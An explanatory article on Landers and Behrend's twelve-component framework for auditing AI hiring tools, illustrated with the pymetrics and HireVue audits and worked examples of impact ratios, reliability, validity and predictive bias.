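# Landers and Behrend's Framework for Judging AI Fairness Audits

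## Why a fairness audit itself needs checking

A fairness audit examines whether a computer model that makes predictions about people puts some groups at an unfair disadvantage. These audits often cover hiring software, which many employers now use to score a résumé, a recorded interview or a set of short games and predict how well an applicant would do the job. Some companies that sell this software pay outsiders to check it for bias, and can then tell customers that it passed an audit. How much customers should trust that result depends on what the auditor examined.

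Landers and Behrend's *Auditing the AI auditors* tries to settle what an auditor should look at. Richard Landers of the University of Minnesota and Tara Behrend of Purdue University are industrial-organizational (I-O) psychologists, who study work, including how to build and check the tests that employers use in hiring. Their article appeared online in 2022 and in the January 2023 print issue of *American Psychologist*. It proposes a "psychological audit", which judges a predictive model about people by the standards of psychological testing, and lists twelve components that such an audit must examine. Despite the title, the framework is a standard for what audits cover, not a scheme for scoring the firms that carry them out.

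Landers explained the motive for the framework in a university news story, Erdman's *Meaningful Standards for Auditing High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence* (2022): many startups do not know the ethical and legal standards that already govern hiring by algorithm, and some harm people out of ignorance. Landers and Behrend, both psychologists, want a company's own auditors to apply the framework while a model is being developed and independent auditors to apply it again afterwards. They intend it for hiring, college admissions and other high-stakes decisions.

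### One word for several kinds of work

When Landers and Behrend's article appeared, vendors were already publishing audits that had little in common. In April 2022, HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* compared what three vendors called an AI audit. One had hired computer scientists to test its engineering, another had hired consultancies to assess bias and validity, and the third regularly had an outside firm check its chatbot's vocabulary for ageist or gendered wording. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) warned in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that without a clear understanding of what auditors do, outsiders can hardly verify a claim that a product has been audited, and that the claim may make bias worse.

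The engineering test concerned pymetrics, a startup that screened applicants with twelve games adapted from psychological studies. For each employer, pymetrics had people who already did the job play the games. It then trained a model to distinguish the play of the high performers, typically 50 to 100 people, from that of a comparison sample from its own database. Applicants who played like the high performers scored well. The employer saw each applicant rated as "Highly Recommended", "Recommended" or "Not Recommended", with cut-offs usually at the 70th and 50th percentiles.

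Pymetrics promised that every model it deployed would satisfy a US rule of thumb about adverse impact. Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group (a racial group, say, or one sex), whatever the cause or intent. Lawyers also call it disparate impact, and they keep it apart from disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their race or sex. The usual measure of adverse impact is the impact ratio:

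impact ratio = (selection rate of one group) ÷ (selection rate of the group selected most often)

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978.

Those guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that their approach to adverse impact conflicts with the Civil Rights Act, and the federal personnel office has since removed references to them from its hiring rules, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them. The National Law Review reports a projected effective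 date of January 2027 for withdrawing the interpretive parts, though the EEOC had not issued a final rule when that article appeared. Auditors can compute the ratio even if the guidelines are withdrawn.

### What the pymetrics auditors checked

Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, led the pymetrics audit in the summer of 2020. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes it in unusual detail. Pymetrics gave the team its source code, including the worked files from seven client projects, and a full dataset for one of them. The auditors examined whether the code computed the impact ratio correctly, whether the models took race or sex as an input, and whether anyone could sneak a biased model past the fairness check. They also reviewed the company's safeguards against human error and the assumptions built into its data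 cleaning.

Part of the audit tested whether someone could cheat the system. The auditors imagined a dishonest client who might have one employee play the games fifty times and pass the results off as fifty people's. They then fed the system manipulated data, and no biased model got through. The human process was weaker, because nothing in the code stopped a pymetrics data scientist from skipping the bias check and uploading a model anyway. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors thought reasonable. They also found that the method for filling in missing game results affected demographic groups differently, but not enough to matter for the outcome of the fairness test.

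Pymetrics paid in full, through a grant to the university, before the auditors delivered any findings. The team kept the right to publish bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix the problems. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites the case as an example of accountable AI done well, and it deserves that praise on independence and access.

The verdict was nonetheless narrow. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues wrote in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, their report to the company, that pymetrics "passed this audit", subject to a list of things they had not examined. They had agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of groups, such as Black men or Asian women. They also did not investigate whether the games measured any human ability, or whether those abilities were related to job performance. They explained that,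 as computer scientists, they lacked the expertise, and Wilson told HR Brew, "I'm not a cognitive scientist." Pymetrics's chief executive said that a separate validation study was under review at the time. The audit established that pymetrics kept its promise about selection rates, but employers could not take it as evidence that the games picked good workers.

HireVue, which sells recorded video interviews and games, hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm, to audit for bias, and Landers Workforce Science to audit for validity. The second firm is Landers's own consultancy, so Landers had worked as a paid auditor before the framework appeared. In *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Fortune, 2021), HireVue's chief data scientist said that ORCAA had sought out a striking range of people, from job seekers to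 the staff who build the models.

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* called the ORCAA audit of HireVue "highly limited" because ORCAA had reviewed the documents for a single assessment and had neither analyzed HireVue's data independently nor tested its models directly. It rated the pymetrics audit much higher for depth and openness. That seems right as a comparison of two audits for discrimination. But HireVue had also paid someone to examine whether its tool measures anything useful, which the more rigorous pymetrics audit did not cover.

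### The vocabulary of testing

US employment guidelines treat a game or a résumé screener as a test if an employer uses it to make employment decisions. As Tippins, Oswald and McPhail (2021) explain in *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools*, the federal definition covers any procedure used as a basis for such a decision. Psychologists have long held all tests to the same few standards, and Landers and Behrend use psychologists' terms for those standards throughout their framework.

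Reliability is how consistent a person's scores are across occasions, raters or versions of a test. In the audit report that HireVue (2021) published, Landers explained that a perfectly reliable measure gives identical scores to two people with the same true level of a trait, and gives one unchanged person the same score on two different days. A bathroom scale that shows the same person a different weight each time is unreliable, and even careful analysis of its readings can reveal little.

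Validity is how well evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of scores, such as predicting job performance. A score might predict success in sales but be useless for choosing accountants, so Tippins and colleagues reject the idea that a technology, such as the video interview, could be valid in general. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. For example, shoe size is easy to measure consistently but would be a poor way to choose a manager.

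The criterion is the outcome that a model is trained or checked against, which machine-learning writers call "ground truth". It might be a supervisor's rating, a sales figure or someone's judgment of who is a good employee. At pymetrics it was the client's record of who performed well. A model can only be as good as its criterion. If supervisors have rated one group unfairly, for example, a model that accurately predicts their ratings will repeat the unfairness.

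Tippins and colleagues, I-O psychologists writing for their own profession, complained that vendors of AI tools seldom documented any of this. Vendors often claimed that their tools had less adverse impact than traditional tests, predicted better, or both, but the evidence was often unavailable.

### A constructed example

A hypothetical comparison of two hiring tools shows why the impact ratio needs this other evidence beside it. An employer has 100 applicants from group X and 100 from group Y. Tool A picks 30 at random from each group. Tool B tests skills that the job requires, and it picks 50 from group X and 35 from group Y.

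Tool A's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.30 = 1.0, which is perfect. Tool B's is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule. Suppose someone knew how every applicant would have done in the job, including those the employer turned away.

| Tool and group | Selected, of 100 | Would do well, among the selected | Would do well, among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A, group X | 30 | 15 of 30 (50%) | 35 of 70 (50%) |
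| Tool A, group Y | 30 | about 12 of 30 (41%) | about 29 of 70 (41%) |
| Tool B, group X | 50 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Tool B, group Y | 35 | 28 of 35 (80%) | 13 of 65 (20%) |

The people Tool A selects are no better than the people it rejects. It also has no reliability, since a second run would produce a different list. An auditor learns from the ratio of 1.0 only that the two groups had equal selection rates. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of AI résumé screeners, describes a similar problem, an "Illusion of Neutrality" in which a tool appears unbiased because it is bad at telling strong candidates from weak ones.

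Tool B predicts well, and a pass means the same thing in both groups, since four in five of those who pass in each group will do the job well. That comes close to how the testing profession defines fairness. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* quotes the professional *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which require that scores mean the same for everyone in the intended population and that irrelevant characteristics give nobody an advantage. That definition does not require equal selection rates. The 0.70 is therefore a reason for an auditor to investigate, because it shows a gap between the groups but not where the gap comes from.

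The 80% figures don't show that Tool B is fair either, because they depend on what "doing well" means and who decided it. *Fairness Is Not Enough* reports an analysis by Sariola and colleagues of data from a large study of age discrimination in hiring. Classifiers that looked unbiased on the usual measures had a gap of ten percentage points once the researchers corrected bias in the recorded outcomes. Part of Tool B might also test something the job does not need, such as speed at a task that isn't done under time pressure, and that part might account for most of Tool B's gap. Another test might predict just as well with a smaller gap. Real auditors also never see the last column of the table, because rejected applicants do not go on to do the job. Psychologists have to design studies to work around this missing information.

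The ratio also has practical weaknesses. It changes with the cut-off score, which is why pymetrics checked its models at both the 50th and 70th percentiles. It is also unstable in small samples. With ten applicants in each group, selecting five from one and four from the other gives 0.8, but selecting five and three gives 0.6, so selecting one fewer person can change whether the tool passes.

The four-fifths rule is still useful as a first check because it is easy to run and will catch large gaps. One of HR Brew's interviewees argued that vendors should start with it now, because a good general standard for audits might be ten or twenty years away. But Tool A would pass it every time, because the rule does not test whether a tool measures what the job requires. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital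 Age* (2026) that this is the lasting question about any screening device under civil rights law.

### What psychologists could add, and why they were missing

That question is an old one in I-O psychology. Psychologists have spent more than a century studying how to measure people's traits and predict their behavior, and Landers and Behrend argue that the debate about AI fairness could use what the field has learned. Behrend told Erdman that the aim was partly to educate developers and users of AI-based assessments about existing requirements for fairness and effectiveness.

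Yet psychologists were often shut out of the discussion. Landers and Behrend blame mismatches between disciplines in terminology, values and goals. In hiring audits, computer scientists use "ground truth" for what psychologists call a criterion. "Bias" is more confusing still, and one person whom HR Brew interviewed recalled a conference session on 26 definitions of it in machine learning alone. Goals differ as well. Wilson and colleagues wrote that fairness was their main concern and that they did not set out to evaluate how well pymetrics's models predicted performance. That is a sensible limit for a computer scientist checking a company's promise about selection rates, but an I-O psychologist would want to know what the scores predict before deciding whether a difference in them is unfair.

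## What the audit must examine: three meanings of fairness and twelve components

An auditor who calls a hiring tool fair might mean that applicants accept it, that it is legal, or that it satisfies a statistical definition. These claims need different evidence, so the auditor first has to settle which one is at issue. Landers and Behrend's *Auditing the AI auditors* offers three "lenses" for doing this: individual attitudes; legality, ethicality and morality; and the meanings embedded in technical fields. The auditor then examines the twelve components.

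A hypothetical résumé scorer can illustrate all of this. A vendor sells it to a company that hires customer-support agents. The vendor trained it on the résumés of 4,000 people the company had hired, using each person's supervisor rating after one year as the criterion. The scorer gives each new résumé a score from 0 to 100, and recruiters interview everyone who gets at least 60.

### Three meanings of fairness

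Individual attitudes are people's own judgments about whether a decision was fair. Psychologists separate judgments about the outcome from judgments about the procedure. A rejected applicant, for example, may dislike the result but accept how the company reached it. An auditor can measure these attitudes by surveying applicants. In the first four studies of *For Me or Against Me?*, people who received an unfavorable decision thought it fairer, and were more willing to accept it, when it came from an AI than from a human. A vendor could cite such a finding to show that applicants trust its scorer, but that trust is weak evidence that the scorer treats groups alike, because rejected applicants can't see how it treated everyone else.

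Legality, ethicality and morality are a society's standards rather than an individual's. In the United States, for example, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes. Many people would also think it wrong for the scorer to take points off for years an applicant spent caring for a sick parent, even where the law allows it.

Technical fields have their own definitions of bias. Statisticians call an estimate biased if it is too high or too low on average. Computer scientists often call a model biased if its selection rates or error rates differ between groups, while psychologists usually want to know whether a score means the same thing for each group.

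A tool can pass under one lens and fail under another. Suppose half of the men who apply score at least 60, but only 35% of the women do. The vendor then lowers the women's cut-off from 60 to 52 so that half of each group gets an interview. The impact ratio is now 1.0, and the scorer satisfies what computer scientists call demographic parity. But using different cut-offs for men and women breaks US law.

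Even technical definitions can conflict with each other. With Tool B, the hypothetical skills test, a pass predicted good performance equally well in both groups. But Tool B selected 40 of the 50 applicants in group X who would do well (80%) and only 28 of the 41 in group Y (68%), so a good applicant from group Y had a worse chance of being selected.

Better programming would not remove this conflict. The share of applicants who would do well differs between the two groups, but a given result, pass or reject, predicts the same chance of doing well in both. Under those conditions, a tool that rejects any good applicants must reject a larger share of them in one group than in the other. An auditor who calls Tool B "unbiased" has chosen one definition over another, and should name that definition and defend it.

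### Five questions about how the model works

Six of the twelve components concern the model: its source data, design, development, features, processes and outputs. These headings come from Landers and Behrend, but their application to the résumé scorer is an illustration based on ordinary practice in psychological testing.

For source data, the auditor needs to know whose records the vendor used and whether those people resemble the applicants the scorer will rate. A breakdown of the 4,000 résumés by year, office and demographic group would help, if the company can produce the same breakdown for its current applicants. Bhatt's *Auditing Predictive A.I. Models for Bias and Fairness*, a short introduction to the framework, gives the deliberately simple example of a retirement home's health model trained on pictures of children. The scorer's data has a less obvious gap, since it leaves out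 everyone the company rejected. If nearly all of the 4,000 people also worked in one city, the auditor has good reason to doubt the scores of applicants elsewhere.

Design includes the choice of what to predict. The vendor chose supervisors' ratings, and the auditor should ask why. The auditor can compare those ratings with a job analysis, a systematic study of what the job requires. Suppose the analysis shows that agents mainly need to solve customers' problems, but supervisors gave their best ratings to agents who kept calls short. The scorer might predict those ratings very accurately, but it would favor people who keep calls short. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* describes a model like this as "competently predicting the wrong thing." The article warns that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it begins only after an institution has chosen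 the system's objective.

Development is the work that turns raw data into a finished model, such as cleaning the data, choosing an algorithm and testing the result. The auditor checks whether the scorer's accuracy would be as high for new applicants as the vendor reports. The vendor's records should show that it tested the scorer on people whose résumés were not used in training. Duplicates are a common problem. If 300 employees each submitted two résumés, and one went into the training data and the other into the test data, the accuracy figure will be too high. It will also be too high if the vendor tried 200 versions of the scorer on the same test data and reported only the best one.

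Features are the information that the model uses. The vendor should be able to list them and justify each one from the job analysis. Customer service experience has an obvious link to the job, but a postcode doesn't, and it can stand in for race even if the vendor removed race from the data. Some sources need more justification than others. *You are what you click* (2022), whose corresponding author is Landers, considers models built from the traces people leave online, which carry much weaker signals of a person's traits than the material test developers usually use. If the vendor started using applicants' social media activity, the auditor should therefore want stronger evidence for it than for a question about past jobs.

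A scorer built on a large language model may have no list of features, since the model processes the whole text of the résumé. The auditor can still submit pairs of résumés that are identical except for the applicant's name, a method researchers have long used to detect discrimination by human employers. If changing the name regularly moves the score by several points, the name is affecting the result, even if the vendor didn't intend it to.

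According to Erdman, Landers and Behrend use "processes" to mean the processing that the AI does. An auditor can score the same résumé repeatedly to check whether the score stays the same, then change details that have nothing to do with the job and check again. *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* did this with Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial products that predict job applicants' personalities. *Fairness Is Not Enough* recounts that the results were substantially unstable and could change with a résumé's file format. Psychologists call such scores unreliable. A difference between men's and women's scores would be hard to interpret if half of it might come from the file formats they used.

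Chatbots make this problem worse. In *How to Survive the AI Revolution in HR*, a white paper for the professional society of I-O psychologists, Gutierrez and Landers (2024) point out that personnel departments are used to software that always responds to the same action in the same way. Modern chatbots can respond differently each time, so nobody can check all of their behavior in advance. An auditor of a chatbot-based résumé scorer should run each résumé through it many times and report how widely the scores vary.

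### Predictive bias and measurement bias

Outputs are the scores. The auditor has to compute the impact ratio and also find out whether a given score means the same thing for everyone. Psychologists look for two kinds of bias here.

Predictive bias occurs when the same score predicts different outcomes for members of different groups. To look for it, the auditor takes people whom the company has hired, compares their scores with their later performance, and fits a regression:

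predicted performance = b0 + b1 × score + b2 × group + b3 × (score × group)

"Group" is 0 for members of group X and 1 for members of group Y. For group X, the last two terms are zero, leaving a line that starts at b0 and rises by b1 with each point of score. For group Y, b2 moves the line up or down, and b3 makes it steeper or flatter. If b2 and b3 are both close to zero, one line fits both groups, and the auditor has found no predictive bias.

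Suppose that supervisors rate agents from 1 to 5, and the auditor finds that b0 is 2.0, b1 is 0.02, b2 is 0.3 and b3 is zero. A score of 60 then predicts a rating of 3.2 for someone in group X and 3.5 for someone in group Y, so members of group Y do better at work than their scores suggest. An applicant from group Y with a score of 45 has the same predicted rating, 3.2, as an applicant from group X with a score of 60, but the company interviews only the applicant with 60, which is a clear sign of failure. A difference in slope could be worse. If b3 were −0.02, it would cancel b1, and the score would not predict ratings in group Y at all.

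However, the regression depends on the ratings. If supervisors underrate every member of group Y by 0.3 points, b2 becomes zero and the predictive bias seems to disappear, although everyone is doing the same work as before. The auditor therefore has to investigate the ratings as well, perhaps by comparing them with records of how many problems each agent solved. Chance could also easily hide a difference of 0.3 if only 15 of the employees come from group Y.

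Measurement bias occurs when people with the same level of a trait get different scores because of their group. Two applicants may be equally good at helping customers, but one writes "answered phones" and the other writes "managed client communications." If the scorer gives higher scores to the grander wording, and applicants from one group have had less résumé coaching, that group will get lower scores for the same skill. The auditor could ask some applicants to handle simulated customer calls, then compare résumé scores across groups among those who did equally well. This doesn't require supervisors' ratings, so it can reveal a problem that the regression misses. The people who grade the calls could also be biased, so the auditor should hide the applicants' identities from them as far as possible.

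Finding a gap doesn't reveal its cause, and *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias (MLMB)* lists several possibilities. The criterion may be biased, as when supervisors underrate a group. Groups may express the same trait through different behavior, as with the two ways of describing phone work. Software may compute features less accurately for some people, for instance by failing to recognize foreign job titles. Finally, training may produce a model that uses or weights features differently for different groups. These causes need different remedies, since better software for recognizing job titles wouldn't correct unfair supervisor ratings. According to the paper, some of the statistical methods needed to reduce measurement bias don't exist yet.

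### What employers, applicants and outsiders understand

A good scorer can still lead to bad decisions if people misunderstand it. Three components therefore concern how people present, discuss and understand information about the model. Landers and Behrend consider this from the perspectives of the people who use the algorithm, the people its decisions affect, and third-party observers. Bhatt's version has the model's developers in place of its users. The difference matters when a company buys its scorer from a vendor, because the vendor may understand the scorer's limits when the recruiters who use it do not.

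The auditor can interview those recruiters and compare their answers with the vendor's manual and sales material. The recruiters might always prefer an applicant who scores 78 to one who scores 75, even though the same résumé's score varies by five points between runs, in which case they would be treating noise as a real difference. Gutierrez and Landers warn that personnel departments often lack the skills to evaluate what vendors tell them, and recommend that employers generally not trust vendors' claims without further research. Gutierrez is chief science officer at SHL, which develops assessments, and Landers's consultancy offers audits. Their advice is sensible despite these ties to the industry, because most research on how well these products work comes from the vendors who developed them.

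Applicants need different information. They need to know that software will score their résumés, what it takes into account, and how to ask for help or challenge a mistake. The auditor can read the company's notices and ask a sample of applicants what they understood. Suppose a blind applicant's résumé loses points because the scorer can't process the format that works best with a screen reader. If the applicant has no way to learn this or ask for a human review, the company has failed on this component, even if its average scores look fine.

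Third-party observers, including regulators, journalists and lawyers, should be able to work out from public documents what the vendor claims and what evidence supports it. A press release that calls the scorer "bias-free" would fail this test if the only evidence behind it is an impact ratio for one job at one company. Research can also be hard to follow. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reanalyzes data from a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan of gender and race bias in résumé screening by language models, and reports the results in a way meant to be more useful to non-scientists. Vendors would need to do something similar for outsiders to judge their claims, because most job applicants can learn very little from a table of regression coefficients.

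### Culture, respect and sound research

Landers and Behrend call the last three "meta-components," because an auditor has to consider them while examining all of the others.

Cultural context affects whether evidence from one place applies in another. Suppose the company opens an office in Japan and starts using its American scorer there. Applicants may describe their achievements more modestly, and their résumés may follow a different format. The auditor would want a new study with local applicants and advice from people who know how hiring works there. A translated scorer with no local evidence is a bad sign, even if the original performed well. Bhatt also observes that, during an audit, people without technical training may notice signs of cultural bias but hesitate to contradict the developers, and suggests that auditors encourage them to say what they think.

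Respect for persons is a principle from the Belmont Report, an influential 1979 American statement on the ethics of research on human beings. It is the duty to treat people as capable of making their own choices and to protect those who are less able to. An auditor of the résumé scorer might ask whether the 4,000 employees knew that the company would give their résumés and ratings to a vendor, and whether they could refuse. Consent forms and data-sharing agreements would help to answer this. If employees handed over their résumés to get a job, and the vendor used them years later to build a product without telling anyone, the scorer has an ethical problem that greater accuracy would not fix.

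The remaining component is the integrity of the research designs behind the developer's claims. The auditor should list each claim, find the study that supports it, and decide whether that study could have shown what the developer claims. For example, the developer might advertise that its scorer reduced the number of agents who quit by 30%. The study might compare the year before the company bought the scorer with the year after. If the company also raised wages that year, the study can't show which change made people stay. A comparison with similar offices that received the same raise but didn't use the scorer would be much more convincing.

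Independent research would help with this, but Gutierrez and Landers note that it often arrives too late. By the time a careful team has tested a product and published the results, the vendor may have changed the product. An auditor should therefore check which version of the scorer each study tested. A favorable study of an older version may still be relevant, but the vendor would have to explain why its changes didn't affect the result.

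### Internal and external audits

Landers and Behrend want both internal audits during development and external audits afterwards, and the timing matters most for source data and design. An internal auditor who discovers that supervisors reward short calls while the vendor is still building the résumé scorer can ask for a better criterion, but an external auditor who discovers it two years later may have to tell the vendor to start again. In the University of Minnesota's *Richard Landers on Psychologists' Involvement in AI Development*, Landers urges developers to work with psychologists from the start when they use AI to address complex human problems, and he includes auditing among the jobs psychologists could do.

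Internal auditors, however, work for the company whose product they are judging and may be reluctant to delay a launch. External auditors are more independent but may see less. *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* needed only query access, so the researchers could submit material and study the results without seeing the code. With that access, an auditor can find out whether a file format changes a score, but not whose résumés the vendor used for training, whether those people agreed, or how many versions of the model the vendor discarded. An external auditor who wants to cover all twelve components therefore needs the vendor's cooperation and, if the vendor refuses, should state which components were left unexamined.

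Erdman reports that Landers and Behrend want auditors to apply the framework to any system said to make meaningful recommendations about how people should be treated, and that they hope to develop more precise standards for particular uses. The twelve headings are therefore useful for a college admissions model as well as a résumé scorer, but an auditor can't tell from the headings alone how much evidence is enough. For example, an auditor who finds that group Y's ratings are 0.3 points higher than their scores predict still has to decide whether the company should stop using the scorer.

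## A real case: Landers's audit of HireVue

Landers's report on HireVue's video interviews and games is dated October 2020, and HireVue released it in April 2021. The audit shows the approach applied to a real vendor, with gaps in the evidence, but it can't serve as a test of the framework because the framework article appeared the following year.

### How Landers worked

Landers judged HireVue by the Uniform Guidelines, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, and the hiring principles of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. Landers started with HireVue's technical report and a series of company presentations, then sent written questions to the company's psychologists and data scientists, took the games and the video interview as an applicant would, and looked at the screens managers use.

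HireVue supplied 983 pages of documents. Landers spent nine hours in meetings and nine hours reading before starting a draft. On the company's blog, Mondragon (2021) described the total as "18 hours of meetings" in *Independent audit affirms the scientific foundation of HireVue assessments*. Nine hours for 983 pages is about 33 seconds a page, though Landers went back to the documents while drafting. HireVue then read the draft and suggested factual corrections, and Landers decided on the final wording.

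According to HR Brew, the audit relied on documents, interviews and trying out the product. Unlike the pymetrics auditors, Landers did not inspect code. The figures in the report are therefore HireVue's own, and Landers warned that the conclusions were only as accurate as the information the company provided.

The job analysis impressed Landers most. For each client's job, HireVue surveys or interviews 10 to 15 high performers and 10 to 15 managers about which competencies matter, from a list of 18 that includes composure and problem solving. It also asks whether people need each competency when they are hired, since an employer has little reason to reject applicants for lacking a skill it plans to teach them. Landers considered this more thorough than what most comparable companies do and found no evident weakness in it.

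### The video interviews

Applicants record answers to fixed questions, and a model scores the answers for particular competencies. HireVue trains each model to predict the ratings that trained people gave to earlier recordings, so those ratings are the criterion. If no model can predict them well enough, HireVue drops the question.

The evidence on reliability was good. HireVue had 181,610 assessments with scores from two occasions, on average 37 days apart. The correlation between first and second scores averaged .72, which Landers judged acceptable. A correlation of 1 would mean that applicants kept exactly the same relative standing, and 0 would mean that the first score didn't help predict the second. The correlations ranged from .51 for the least consistent competency to .82 for the most consistent, so a client who relies on the least consistent one gets much less reliable scores.

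Agreement among the human raters was less reassuring, ranging from .48 to .72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Landers called this a little lower than desirable and compared it with a reliability of .84 from an older review of structured interviews, while noting that the two figures might not be on the same scale. HireVue had trained its raters by a well-regarded method, so the low agreement had no obvious explanation. Low agreement matters because a model can't learn a clear standard from ratings by people who disagree about it.

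As evidence of validity, HireVue reported an average correlation of .47 between interview scores and later outcomes, over 20 studies with 83,569 people. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 66% of people who score above the median would also perform above the median, compared with 50% if scores were unrelated to performance. Landers objected that HireVue had not described the outcomes in enough depth. HireVue had labeled them only with phrases such as "job performance" and "turnover."

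A later study shows why the labels matter. In *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, Liff, Mondragon and colleagues tested HireVue's interview models in five organizations and described what the models were predicting, such as customers' satisfaction with call-center agents in one organization and supervisors' ratings of maintenance workers on a three-point scale in another. The average correlation was .24, about half the earlier figure of .47, and would put 58 of 100 high scorers above the median. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue, so they had no motive to make the product look weak. The earlier figure could still be correct, because the 20 studies might have included models built to predict one client's own outcomes, but readers of the audit report can't check whether they did.

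Landers also asked for a table of correlations between the competency scores, and Liff and colleagues published one. Scores for different competencies correlated at .58 on average, and communication correlated at .74 with the rest. So an employer who pays for five competency scores may be getting something closer to one general impression of how well each applicant answers questions.

HireVue's evidence of practical benefit was a comparison of sales at a cosmetics retailer before and after the retailer adopted the product. Average sales rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation between 2017 and 2019. Landers pointed out that the economy had also strengthened in those years and that the study did nothing to separate the two causes.

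### The games

The quality of the evidence varied much more for the games. The best-supported ones measure cognitive ability and mostly resemble established tests of memory and reasoning. Their retest correlations ranged from .60 to .81 and were higher for longer sets of games. In a sample of 328 people, scores correlated between .51 and .67 with established tests.

HireVue had no reliability data for its emotional-intelligence games, though it had some evidence of validity for three of them. E-motions, in which players identify emotions, correlated at .41 with an established test of the same skill, and two games that simulate workplace messaging correlated at .45 and .36 with a test of managing other people's emotions. HireVue had never compared Pulse, its impulse-control game, with any existing measure of impulse control.

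The personality game, Portrait, asks applicants which of two pictures is more like them and turns their choices into scores on five broad traits. Most of the scores worked as intended. But the emotional-stability score correlated more strongly with an established questionnaire's measure of extraversion than with its measure of emotional stability. A calm but quiet applicant might therefore score low on emotional stability, and an employer might reject that person without learning that the game had measured the wrong trait.

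Landers also found that HireVue did not always say whose data it had used to develop a scoring method and whose data it had used to test that method. Many validity figures seemed to come from the development samples, so they may be too high. Landers wanted HireVue to label its samples clearly throughout its documents.

HireVue employees have since worked on some of this. Leutner, Codreanu and colleagues, in *Game based assessments of cognitive ability in recruitment*, validated a cognitive game with data from 11,574 assessments. The sample is much larger than the one the audit had, but the study covers the kind of game that already had the best evidence.

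### Group differences

Landers found no significant sign of adverse impact in HireVue's tables, which showed similar pass rates by race, gender and age. The report calls this "quite unsurprising" because HireVue removes adverse impact while it builds its models. Liff and colleagues describe how the company did this for the models in their study. In simplified form, the software looks for the model that makes this total as small as possible:

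prediction error + λ × (size of the model's weights) + β × (differences between groups)

The λ term makes the model less likely to fit quirks in the data. The β term penalizes it for giving groups different scores. If β is zero, there is no such penalty. A higher β shrinks the differences between groups, but the scores then follow the human ratings less closely. Psychologists call this conflict the diversity–validity dilemma, and *New strategies for addressing the diversity–validity dilemma with big data* (2023) describes it as one of the enduring challenges in choosing employees. Two I-O psychologists looked at the results for various values of β and chose a compromise.

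The similar pass rates show that the adjustment worked on HireVue's own data. Pass rates may be less similar among a new client's applicants, so Landers recommended a separate study for each client. The interview figures also assumed a cut-off at the 34th percentile, which fails only the bottom third. An employer who interviews just the top tenth could see very different impact ratios. The report also includes no test of predictive bias.

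### A favorable verdict on uneven evidence

Landers nonetheless concluded that HireVue "reaches or exceeds industry standards" and that the audit had "exposed no weaknesses that critically undermine HireVue's approach." The gaps don't contradict this conclusion, because Landers was comparing HireVue with the rest of the industry and judging its approach as a whole. A company can study jobs more carefully than its competitors and still sell a game it has never properly validated. The verdict seems fair for the interviews and the cognitive games, but it is too generous to the emotional-intelligence games. An employer considering Pulse would learn more from the single sentence about its missing validation than from the general conclusion.

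HireVue's publicity left out the weaknesses. Its press release (HireVue, 2021) quoted the favorable conclusion in full and said the audit "affirms the scientific foundation" of its assessments. Both the release and Mondragon also quote Landers in words that differ from the published report. In their version, he praises a job analysis that results in trustworthy evidence "and subsequent hiring decisions." The report calls the evidence trustworthy but says only that the job analysis is a strong foundation for later decisions. HireVue did publish the 18-page report, so readers could compare it with the publicity.

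The verdict is also limited to the products HireVue sold in 2020. *Better hiring science means better hiring results*, a current page on HireVue's website, describes an AI interviewer made up of several software agents and says the company has independent audits every year. Landers's findings don't cover the new interviewer.

### The report and the twelve components

The table below assesses Landers's report under the twelve headings that *Auditing the AI auditors* introduced later. The judgments in the table are not Landers's or Behrend's. The published report is headed "Executive Summary," so Landers may have examined matters that it doesn't mention.

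| Component | Covered? | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Partly | Samples for the games, but little about whose interviews trained the models |
| Design | Yes | Job analysis, competencies and the use of human ratings as the criterion |
| Development | Yes | Rater training, choice of questions and removal of group differences |
| Features | Barely | Pictures in the personality game, but no list of what the interview models use |
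| Processes | Partly | Use of one model on several questions, but no repeated scoring of the same recording |
| Outputs | Partly | Reliability, validity and pass rates, but no test of predictive bias |
| Users' understanding | Barely | Landers saw the managers' screens but reports nothing about what recruiters understand |
| Applicants' understanding | No | Landers took the assessments, but the report includes no applicants' views |
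| Outside observers' understanding | Partly | A warning that judges may not know one of HireVue's accuracy measures |
| Cultural context | No | Nothing about whether scores work in other countries or languages |
| Respect for persons | Barely | Help for disabled applicants, but nothing about consent to the use of recordings |
| Research designs | Yes | Criticism of unclear samples, vague outcomes and the sales comparison |

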